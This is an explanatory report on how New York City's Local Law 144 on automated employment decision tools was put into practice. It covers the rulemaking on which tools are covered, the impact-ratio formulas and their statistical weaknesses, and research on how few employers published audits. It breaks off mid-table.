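# New York City's rules on hiring algorithms: how Local Law 144 was put into practice

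## The law, its rules and which hiring tools they cover

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is about software that scores, sorts or ranks applicants for jobs and promotions. Employers with many applicants use such software to decide whose application a recruiter reads or who gets an interview. If the software favours men over women, or one ethnic group over another, it does so across every application it handles, and the applicants and the employer might not notice. The law is meant to have an outsider measure such differences and the employer publish the figures.

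The legal term for the software is "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT). Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer or employment agency may use an AEDT to screen people in the city only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The audit compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, using formulas explained in the next section. The employer must also notify candidates and employees who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them.

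The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law. It may hire an independent auditor for its product, but the employer is responsible for making sure the tool has been audited, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law. Under its guidance, a tool is used "in the city" if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, if a fully remote job belongs to an office there, or if an employment agency in the city does the screening. The duty to give notice depends on where the applicant lives. Someone in New Jersey who applies for a job in Manhattan is therefore covered by the audit requirement but has no right to the notice.

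### From statute to final rules

The Council passed the law on November 10, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned a month later. It took effect on January 1, 2023. The law did not define its most important phrase, "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so DCWP set out to define it in rules. It published a first draft on September 23, 2022 and a second on December 23, 2022. It adopted the final rules on April 6, 2023 (Perkins Coie, *New York City Adopts Final Rules*, 2023).

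DCWP postponed enforcement to April 15, 2023 because of the number of comments on the first draft, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). More than 240 people attended the hearing on the second draft on January 23, 2023, and ten of them spoke, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2023). DCWP then postponed enforcement again, to July 5, 2023.

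### What counts as an AEDT

The law applies to a tool only if it meets four conditions, which concern how the software works, what it produces, what kind of decision the employer uses it for, and how much its output counts in that decision. The definitions below come from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*.

**How the software works.** The statute covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. DCWP reads this as techniques that generate a prediction or classification. A computer must also at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one matters, to improve accuracy. A program that learns from past hiring data how much a degree should count meets this condition, but a points table in which a manager has set a degree at ten points does not. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, an interview study of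 people working under the law, point out that the law doesn't cover weights a person sets by hand, even if they are deliberately discriminatory. They also read the definition as limiting the law to deep learning, which seems too narrow, because an ordinary regression qualifies if a computer fits the weights.

The law covers a tool only if it issues a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. Software that only converts résumés between file formats or transcribes interviews isn't covered. Daniel Schwarz (2023), in *Regarding the New Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021*, objected to this exclusion on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). He wrote that transcription tools have known racial biases, and that a flawed transcript can become the input to another tool that scores the candidate.

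The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to screen, meaning to determine whether a candidate or an employee up for promotion should advance. Screening at any stage counts. But a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position, so an employer may use the same software without an audit to search a bank of résumés or to choose whom to invite to apply.

**How much the output counts.** This is the condition that people have fought over. An employer "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion with a tool in any of these cases:

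- it relies "solely on a simplified output", with no other factors considered;
- it uses the output as one of several criteria and the output is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set";
- it uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

An employer might rank applicants on a résumé score from a machine-learning tool, a skills test marked by staff, and a manager's rating. If the résumé score counts for 40%, the test for 35% and the rating for 25%, the law applies because the résumé score outweighs each of the others, even though it makes up less than half the total. If all three count equally, the law does not apply unless the employer also lets the résumé score overrule the rest. An equally weighted résumé score can still decide which applicant ranks higher. If two applicants both get 70 on the test and 70 from the manager,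 but the tool gives one 90 and the other 30, their averages are about 77 and 57, and the difference is due entirely to the tool's scores.

Suppose the résumé score alone decides who gets an interview, and managers then choose among the people they interview. The law applies because the employer considered nothing else when choosing whom to interview. DCWP's final rules include a similar example, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews. Under the rules, the employer needs an audit even though the tool does not make the final hiring decision. The law would also apply if a recruiter had shortlisted someone and the employer dropped her because of a low score.

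In the 40% example, the employer needs an audit even though people supply most of the judgment. Accounts of the law often get this wrong, and two views in an article from SHRM (2024), the Society for Human Resource Management, conflict with the rules. The article described the final scope as covering only tools that run "without any human oversight". In the same article, the journalist Hilke Schellmann reported that vendors and employers consider themselves exempt because people make the final decision after looking at the rankings.

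Coverage depends on how an employer uses the software, so two companies can buy the same product and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies to them. As Groves and colleagues observe, employers largely decide this themselves. The absence of an audit on an employer's website therefore doesn't show whether the employer is complying with the law.

### What changed between the drafts

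Changes to the definition of covered tools across the drafts were more mixed than critics of the rules often suggest when they say lobbying narrowed it.

| Part of the definition | September 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the sole factor | Included | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Output outweighs every other criterion | Included | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Output against other conclusions | "overrule or modify" | "overrule" | "overrule" |
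| Refining the model by cross-validation or with training and testing data | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Whom the tool screens | "someone" | A candidate or an employee considered for promotion | Unchanged |

Most of the restriction was in the first draft, DCWP's September *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It included all three cases, among them the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion. DCWP's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, in December, removed the phrase "or modify". The change matters when a recruiter thinks well of a candidate, sees a low score and moves her from "yes" to "maybe". The employer would have needed an audit under the September wording, but under the December and April wording it can argue that the score only adjusted the recruiter's view and did not overrule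 it.

December's change to the word "screen" had less effect, because the September draft already defined a candidate as someone who had applied for a specific position, and the statute refers to screening candidates and employees. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, still objected in *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) that the new wording more explicitly left out the targeting of job advertisements, which can keep some workers from hearing of an opening.

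In its final rules in April, DCWP widened the definition by dropping a condition that had been in both drafts. The drafts had required the model's inputs and parameters to come from cross-validation or from training and testing data. Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting a model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. The condition would have rewarded careless work, because a vendor who had fitted a model once and never tested it could have claimed that the law did not cover the model.

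### The dispute over narrowing

The main complaint is that "substantially assist" ordinarily means to help a good deal, but DCWP turned it into something close to "decide". In what Schwarz called the most absurd case, an employer uses two AEDTs and gives them equal weight, so neither falls under the rules. One could answer that the combined scores are a single output, but nothing in the rules settles the point.

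In a letter in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, drew on its experience of how employers use these products. It considered it extremely rare for a tool to meet any of the three cases. For instance, an AI interview product shows the recruiter a computed personality score on the same screen as the candidate's profile and assessment results, or a click away. The employer can then say that the score was neither the only factor nor the main one, and that it was not used to overrule anyone. BABL AI urged DCWP to delete its definition of the phrase and rely on the statute's wording alone.

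Two other commenters warned that employers could avoid the rules by how they described their hiring decisions. CDT said employers could label a tool's output a "recommendation" that managers then rubber-stamp. It proposed covering any output that is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision". Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in its comment letter to DCWP that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no factor weighing most, and that officials would find this hard to disprove.

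Employers and vendors had the opposite worry, that the law would cover routine office software. ADP, a payroll and personnel company, had welcomed the September test because it limited the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision and excluded supplementary uses. SHRM's *Comments regarding the revised rule* (2023) called even the December definition too broad. SHRM argued that the definition might cover a program that sorts applicants by the hours they can work, and asked DCWP to exclude scheduling tools, skill-screening technologies and personality assessments. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the definition to cover only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision. Amanda Blair, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM in 2024 that the law placed a huge burden on personnel departments, which had to understand each of their tools and work out whether the definition covered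 it.

Outside lawyers disagreed about how broad the September draft was. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) found that DCWP's definitions narrowed the statute's wording, while Seyfarth called them broad and expected them to cover résumé scanners, personality tests and chatbots that reject applicants. Both can be right, since the definitions could be narrower than the statute and still cover many products. After the final rules came out, lawyers at Gibson Dunn noted in Law360's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023) that employers appeared free to use a tool without an audit if its output fell outside the three cases.

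DCWP gave little explanation for its choice, citing "greater focus" in its final notice as the reason for the December change. CDT replied that deleting "or modify" instead opened a loophole. The critics seem right on this point. A test based on weights is clear when an employer writes the weights down, as in the 40% example. But a recruiter looking at a screen full of information has no weights, and in that case the rules don't provide the certainty employers wanted or the coverage critics wanted.

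Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who had followed the law since before its adoption, commented on the first draft. In her statement, posted on DCWP's page for that round, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), she wrote that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the conversation, while job candidates and employees, whom the law is meant to protect, were missing from it. She mainly recommended that the city bring them into both the rulemaking and the enactment of the law.

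Groves and colleagues examined the lobbying as well as the 46 comments from the January 2023 round. Commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers of hiring algorithms, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Few labour unions or other worker groups commented, and only a few comments dealt in detail with what the rules would mean for job seekers, which bears out part of Stoyanovich's complaint. The researchers then sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, including people who conducted audits, prepared companies for them or gave legal advice.

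Most of the auditors interviewed liked the spirit of the law but thought it was a poor auditing mechanism. One said that the AEDT definition "creates huge loopholes". Interviewees who knew the drafting history said that AI vendors and large employers had tried to weaken it. According to the study, industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The letters clearly show that vendors and employers asked for a narrower law, but it is harder to show that their requests led to one. The requirement that an output outweigh every other criterion dates from September 2022, before the public comment period opened, so the comments cannot explain it. Private pressure might, but the study relies on its interviewees for evidence of that, and people who sell audits gain customers from a wider definition. Some of the people who wrote the study had also filed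 comments in the January round.

DCWP also rejected some industry requests. The September draft would have let a company's own staff audit a tool if they had not built or used it. In December DCWP changed the draft to bar auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. ADP, SHRM and the Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to restore the September wording, but it kept the bar in the final rules.

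Groves and colleagues also call the "substantially assist" language a last-minute addition. If so, the Council added it before passing the law in November 2021, ten months before DCWP's first draft of the rules. The phrase is in the amended bill that became law, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*. Some civil society groups wanted the phrase deleted, but DCWP only had the power to define it.

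### Publication and notice

Before using a tool covered by the law, an employer must publish the information listed in section 5-303 of the final rules. This includes the date of the latest audit, the source of its data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the date the employer begins using the tool. The information must remain in the employment section of the company's website, or behind a clearly labelled link, for at least six months after the tool is last used. Employers do not have to send the audit to DCWP, and the city keeps no central collection of audits.

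Section 5-304 covers the notice to individuals. The employer must tell people that it will use an AEDT and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can notify job applicants on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or e-mail. For employees up for promotion, it can use a written policy instead of the website. The employer must also either post what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, or explain how to request this information in writing and answer requests within 30 days. If disclosure would break another law or interfere with a law enforcement investigation, the employer may explain why instead of providing the information.

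The waiting period of 10 business days drew strong protests. SHRM called it infeasible. The hospital system NYU Langone Health, in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year and warned that a delay would prolong staff shortages. DCWP's later guidance removes most of this difficulty. A website notice need not refer to a particular job, and the waiting period starts when the notice goes up, even if the job is posted later. An employer can therefore post one general notice, wait 10 business days, and then use the tool for any new vacancy without further delay. But an applicant may never see the notice unless she looks for it.

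Under Local Law 144, a candidate who does not want to be scored by software can ask for another process, but the employer is free to refuse. The statute requires only that the notice let a candidate "request an alternative selection process or accommodation". Under the final rules, the employer must explain how to make the request but does not have to provide an alternative process. Many descriptions of the law wrongly give candidates a stronger right. Groves and colleagues write of a right to opt out in favour of a human decision, and ADP's first comment used similar language. Mike Fetzer, who commented on the first draft of the rules, asked DCWP why employers should have to explain how to request something they need not offer. Schwarz called the result "an empty protection". Other laws may entitle a candidate to a reasonable accommodation, for example because of a disability.

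## How a bias audit is calculated, and what its formulas miss

Once an employer decides that the law covers its tool, the tool needs a bias audit, which the New York City Council defined as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The audit must include a test for disparate impact, which measures how the tool's results differ between groups. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Council gave no formulas, but DCWP supplied them in its final rules as a minimum that auditors may add to.

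The rules bar auditors who have a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor, or who have ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a paper on the evidence AI audits need, calls this an external auditor, as opposed to a third-party auditor such as a regulator or a journalist, whom the audited company does not hire. The city has no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's FAQ, and the rules require no qualifications.

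### The formulas

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates:

- selection rate = people in the group who advance (or get the classification) ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, meaning the middle one, and calculates:

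- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group
- impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the group with the highest rate

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. If the highest rate for any group is 50%, the Hispanic women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8.

The auditor runs the calculation once by sex, once by race or ethnicity, and once by the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, the combined table has 14 groups. A tool can treat men and women alike overall, and Black and white applicants alike, but still disadvantage Black women. Only the combined table would show this. The auditor leaves out people whose sex or race is unknown but must report how many there are.

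If a tool sorts people into several classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each class. The rules give no instructions for unfavourable classes. If a tool tags 40% of women and 20% of men as likely to quit, women get an impact ratio of 1.00 and men 0.50, so a reader who takes a low ratio as a bad sign would wrongly think the tool had harmed the men.

### No pass mark

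The best-known benchmark for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with that part of the guidelines. But neither the law nor DCWP's rules set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

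According to DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. A low impact ratio does not decide a federal case by itself, because the employer can try to show that its selection procedure is job-related and a business necessity.

The federal basis for these calculations is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's reading of disparate-impact law, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The commission also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reported in July that the commission projected final action for November. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised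 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescission would not change the city's formulas, because the rules contain them in full. The categories are less secure, because both the law and the rules take them from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the sex and race of their workers, and EEOC (2026) has proposed to end the requirement to file it. If that happens, the city's definition of a category will refer to a report that employers no longer have to file, and the city may need to write its own list.

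### The résumé-screening example

DCWP's rules include an example in which a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers that used its résumé screener. These are some of the 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
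| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest rate, so every other group's rate is divided by theirs. For Black men, that is 42.0 ÷ 52.2, or 0.806.

An employer that applied the four-fifths rule to this table would worry about the wrong group. Native American women fall just below 0.8, but if the tool had selected one more of them, their rate would be 8 out of 17 and their ratio about 0.90. Black men pass, yet their gap of 10 percentage points is much harder to put down to luck. An ordinary significance test gives a gap that large about once in 70 times if the tool really selects both groups at the same rate. (Comparing everyone with the highest of 14 groups makes some gaps look larger than they are, so one shouldn't lean on that figure too heavily.)

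The federal guidelines cover both situations. Under them, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The city's rules adopted the ratio without these qualifications, and they don't require auditors to report any measure of uncertainty. Some auditors do more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic et al., 2024) sets out the criteria that the audit firm BABL AI uses for Local Law 144, which include significance calculations for differences in selection rates.

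The example also contains a mistake. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but in the combined table it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. The error is probably in the table by race, because the combined table's totals match those in the table by sex. The Hispanic impact ratio is 0.97 using the table by race and about 0.84 using the combined table.

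### Small groups

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 Native American women make up 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could drop the only ratio below 0.8. The summary must still give the reason for the exclusion and the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the highest group's rate.

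Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the exclusion. They work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits and software for automating them. They cite census figures in which American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of New Yorkers, and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. They argue that auditors can leave out the people most vulnerable to bias. They overstate this when they write that the law "systematically excludes" these groups, since the exclusion is optional and covers only the ratio. A ratio based on a handful of people would also be of little use.

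The better objection is that the threshold depends on a group's share of the sample, not its size. In the rules' other example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". A group of four is 2.4% of that sample, so the auditor has to report its ratio. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had also scored above it, in place of a woman from another group, their rate would have been 100%, and every other group would have been compared with them. The ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75, and for white men from 0.47 to 0.35, though those men's own results hadn't changed. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. A minimum number of people would have made more sense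 than a percentage.

### Tools that give scores

DCWP changed the formula for scores during the rulemaking. Its first draft, in September 2022, compared the groups' average scores, but the ratio of two averages depends on the scale. If women average 80 and men 90, the ratio is 0.89. If the vendor then subtracts 70 points from everyone, the averages become 10 and 20 and the ratio falls to 0.5, even though every applicant keeps the same rank. The December draft and the final rules use the share of each group that scores above the median, which stays the same when every score drops by the same amount.

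But employers rarely advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then interviews the 20 people with the highest scores, 16 of whom are men. Men's selection rate is 16% and women's is 4%, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the published audit would still give 1.0.

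Coarse scores cause another problem. If a tool rates people from one to three stars and more than half get three, the median is three and nobody is above it. Every scoring rate is then zero, so the ratio can't be calculated.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, analysed both formulas while the rules were still in draft. They work at Holistic AI, a London company. Their starting point is that a scoring tool treats two groups equally only if the same share of each is above the cut-off at every possible cut-off, whereas the city checks one. They built three artificial cases to show what can go wrong:

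- Both groups average 50, but one group's scores are bunched together and the other's are spread out. A high cut-off favours the spread-out group and a low one favours the bunched group. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, for example, a cut-off of 60 gives the bunched group a ratio of about 0.2.
- One group scores around 50, while the other splits into a cluster around 20 and a cluster around 80. With a high enough cut-off, the employer selects only people from the split group.
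- The lower halves of the two groups score alike, but the better candidates score around 70 in one group and around 80 in the other. All the bias is above the median.

In all three, the average-score ratio and the median ratio are at or close to 1.

Artificial cases show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common, so Filippi and colleagues examined data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. They checked each model for sex and ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In 16 of these, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on the same side of 0.8 for every group. The table shows the groups for which the two ratios disagreed, along with two alternative measures.

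| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | Average over all cut-offs | Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

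For models 3 and 5, the city's formula clearly misses a disparity. For model 1, the two ratios are nearly the same but fall on either side of 0.8, and for model 2, the median exaggerates the problem. So in these data the formula was usually right and occasionally quite wrong. The company's cut-off was also in the middle of the scale, where the two ratios were not expected to differ much. An employer that takes only the top tenth could see larger errors.

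The two right-hand columns are the measures that Filippi and colleagues propose. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of applicants. The city uses only R(0.5). The first alternative is the average of R(p) as p goes from 0 to 1:

AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp

The second, PfDI, is the share of values of p for which R(p) is at least 0.8. Both measures can give more weight to the cut-offs an employer is likely to use, but without those weights they are not clearly better than the median. At the paper's suggested threshold of 0.8 for both, AucDI misses the disparities in models 3 and 5. PfDI catches them but also flags model 2, which did little harm at the real cut-off. The paper recommends calculating several measures, and treating the tool as a simple yes-or-no selection when the cut-off is known.

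There is a good case for the city's simpler formulas, which need only the tool's results and the applicants' sex and race. More demanding tests of fairness compare the tool's predictions with how well people actually did the job, which an employer can't know for applicants it rejected. An impact ratio also means the same thing for a personality test and a résumé screener, and many employers already knew it from the federal guidelines. Anyone with a calculator can check it, as the Hispanic figures show. For scores, the rules use the median as the cut-off for every product, so a buyer can compare two vendors whose customers hire at very different rates. The rules could keep these advantages and also require the ratio at the cut-off the employer really uses, which auditors may now include but don't have to.

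### Which data the auditor may use

Section 5-302 of the rules requires historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool on candidates or employees. The data may come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling data helps small employers, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose an employer's tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. If the vendor's other customers advance 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The employer can publish the pooled ratio even if it has enough data for its own audit. According to DCWP's FAQ, the pooled companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

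An employer may use an audit based on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. In one of the rules' examples, an employment agency that has used a tool for six months and has too little data of its own can add its data to a pool or rely on test data. In another, an employer with three years of sufficient data may not use test data. The audit summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how the data were generated or obtained. DCWP sets no other requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices".

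Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from a name or use software to infer it. An employer with thousands of applicants can therefore lack usable data because it never asked them for their race or sex.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino write that the law has no data requirements, which overlooks section 5-302. They are right that an auditor can use data from any period and any part of the country, though the FAQ asks for an explanation if someone has restricted the data. The mix of applicants in some published audits makes them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits easier to compare, but it would also leave more employers with too little data.

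### What is left to the auditor

The rules don't define "statistically significant", and DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, repeats the phrase without explaining it. So the auditor decides what it means, and the choice makes a big difference. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. Few employers could reach that number in all 14 combined groups.

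Cen and Alur argue that the phrase "statistically significant" is confused. A significance test checks whether the data are strong enough to reject an assumption, such as that the tool is unbiased. It can't confirm the assumption, so if the tool is unbiased, collecting more data won't make the audit "statistically significant". They add that presuming compliance rewards employers for handing over little data, because the auditor then can't prove anything against them, while presuming noncompliance would give employers a reason to hand over more.

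The argument about incentives fits Local Law 144 only loosely, because the law's audits don't end in a pass or fail and a small sample can produce alarming ratios by chance. But an employer with little historical data may use test data, which gives the auditor much more freedom. Cen and Alur note that different ways of constructing test data can lead to very different results. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

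Even with real data, someone has to decide what counts as success. Lam and colleagues give the example of choosing between the share of applicants who get an interview and the share who get hired. They also describe a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who knew this would look at who appears on that page. BABL AI asks its clients to justify such choices and to show that someone in the company is accountable for bias and has assessed the risks, neither of which the law requires.

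Under BABL AI's approach, the client does the calculations and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues say this keeps auditors from judging their own work, though they accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Cen and Alur would let every auditor at least run the tool on inputs the auditor chooses. The city's rules don't require this, so an auditor can complete the calculations from a spreadsheet without running the software.

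Galdon Clavell and González Sendino raise the same worry from their own work, since auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. They propose that regulators randomly select a small percentage of audited systems and run them with the developers and auditors to check that the data match the system in use. They also want audits to cover the steps before and after the tool, and to test whether a trait such as spoken language is a proxy for race. Eticas would gain from wider requirements because it sells an audit that covers more of the hiring process. The proposal for random checks is easier to accept because it would test the work of auditors, including Eticas.

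## What employers published and what researchers found in it

The city keeps no collection of audits, so finding out what employers have published means searching their websites one at a time. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, a team from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports searched the websites of 391 employers. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

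### The search of 391 employers

The researchers trained 155 Cornell students for an hour and asked them to behave like job seekers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and saved anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers discarded anything that was neither, then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. The replies added two audits.

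Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the same study, gives 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. These figures and the study's are both correct, because the summary counts only employers that were advertising jobs in New York City when the students looked. The other 124 had no city openings at the time, but four of them had posted an audit and one a notice. The 267 are the better group for judging the law, though the share with an audit is about 5% with or without the other 124.

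The 5% figure describes the employers sampled, not New York employers in general. The researchers drew their sample at random from a list of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers from a pilot study. The pilot had already found audits from 14 employers, so the list probably included more employers with published audits than an ordinary list would. On the other hand, the students may have overlooked some audits, and because they didn't apply for any jobs, they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

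Real job seekers would probably find less than the students did. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers put the documents in website footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31% of the documents the students marked as possible audits were audits. Just 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law.

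### Null compliance

It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know this, and they call the situation "null compliance": an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may:

- use no AEDT
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the definition
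- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- send its notices by e-mail or post
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer that uses an AEDT while still looking for an auditor is breaking the law, but its website looks the same as that of an employer that has no AEDT and is complying. (A missing notice may have been sent by e-mail, but the audit has to be on the website.) Researchers can therefore count the employers that have published, but they can't calculate a violation rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

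Wright and colleagues sent 387 follow-up e-mails, and 26 employers completed their survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That explanation may be common, but the response rate of about 7% is too low to establish how common, and the researchers had no power to check whether the employers were right.

### Employers that opted out

Lawyers and consultants gave reporters a similar account. *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black's September 2023 article for the Cybersecurity Law Report, describes three justifications for not publishing. The most common in the interviews was that people played a large enough part in the decision. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said several clients had set their audits aside after the final rules came out because they believed their tools did not outweigh other factors. That condition had been in the draft rules since September 2022,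 so those clients may have been slow to notice it.

A lawyer reported that other companies had discussed excluding New York jobs from automated screening, but didn't know whether any had done so. The third justification was that "publish" meant showing the audit to candidates rather than to the public. This is hard to defend, since the rules require employers to post the summary on their websites.

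In *'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law* (Ottaway, 2024), lawyer Reid Skibell said employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply. Amanda Blair of Fisher Phillips told SHRM that disclosure invites scrutiny, and that an employer might prefer to wait until the city was enforcing the law in earnest and its scope was clearer.

Some employers seem to have given up the software. Bradford Newman of Baker McKenzie told Ottaway that some of his clients had decided AI tools were not worth using in the city. Michael Schulman of Morrison & Foerster described the same reaction in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, and said some clients feared they would reach fewer diverse candidates without the tools. One employer in Wright and colleagues' survey confirmed that it used AEDTs elsewhere but not for New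 York jobs.

An employer that drops its tool complies with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change things by making companies ask whether they need these tools at all. Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the software. None of these accounts includes hiring figures from before and after, and most come second-hand from lawyers who don't name their clients, so they show that some employers react this way but not how many.

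### Are employers withholding bad audits?

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so Wright and colleagues had 13 different reports, containing 386 impact ratios. Only nine of the ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. The researchers suspect that employers withhold bad results.

Their main reason is that auditors told Groves and colleagues, in the interview study described earlier, that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

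Employers have an incentive not to publish their results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing the employer for discrimination, and the law does not protect employers that disclose one. Wright and colleagues put the fine for not publishing at no more than $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a federal case could cost much more. The risk of being fined also looks small. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a 2025 review.

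But high ratios have possible explanations other than selective publication. Vendors know the four-fifths rule and have good reason to design their products to meet it. The city's formulas can also produce a high ratio for a tool that has a disparity, either because the data are pooled or because the formula uses the median. The researchers say their data fit selective publication but can't prove it. Proof would require audits that employers never posted.

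Fleischer-Black's comparison of five early audits suggests that sample size matters too:

| Employer | Applications in the audit | Lowest impact ratio |
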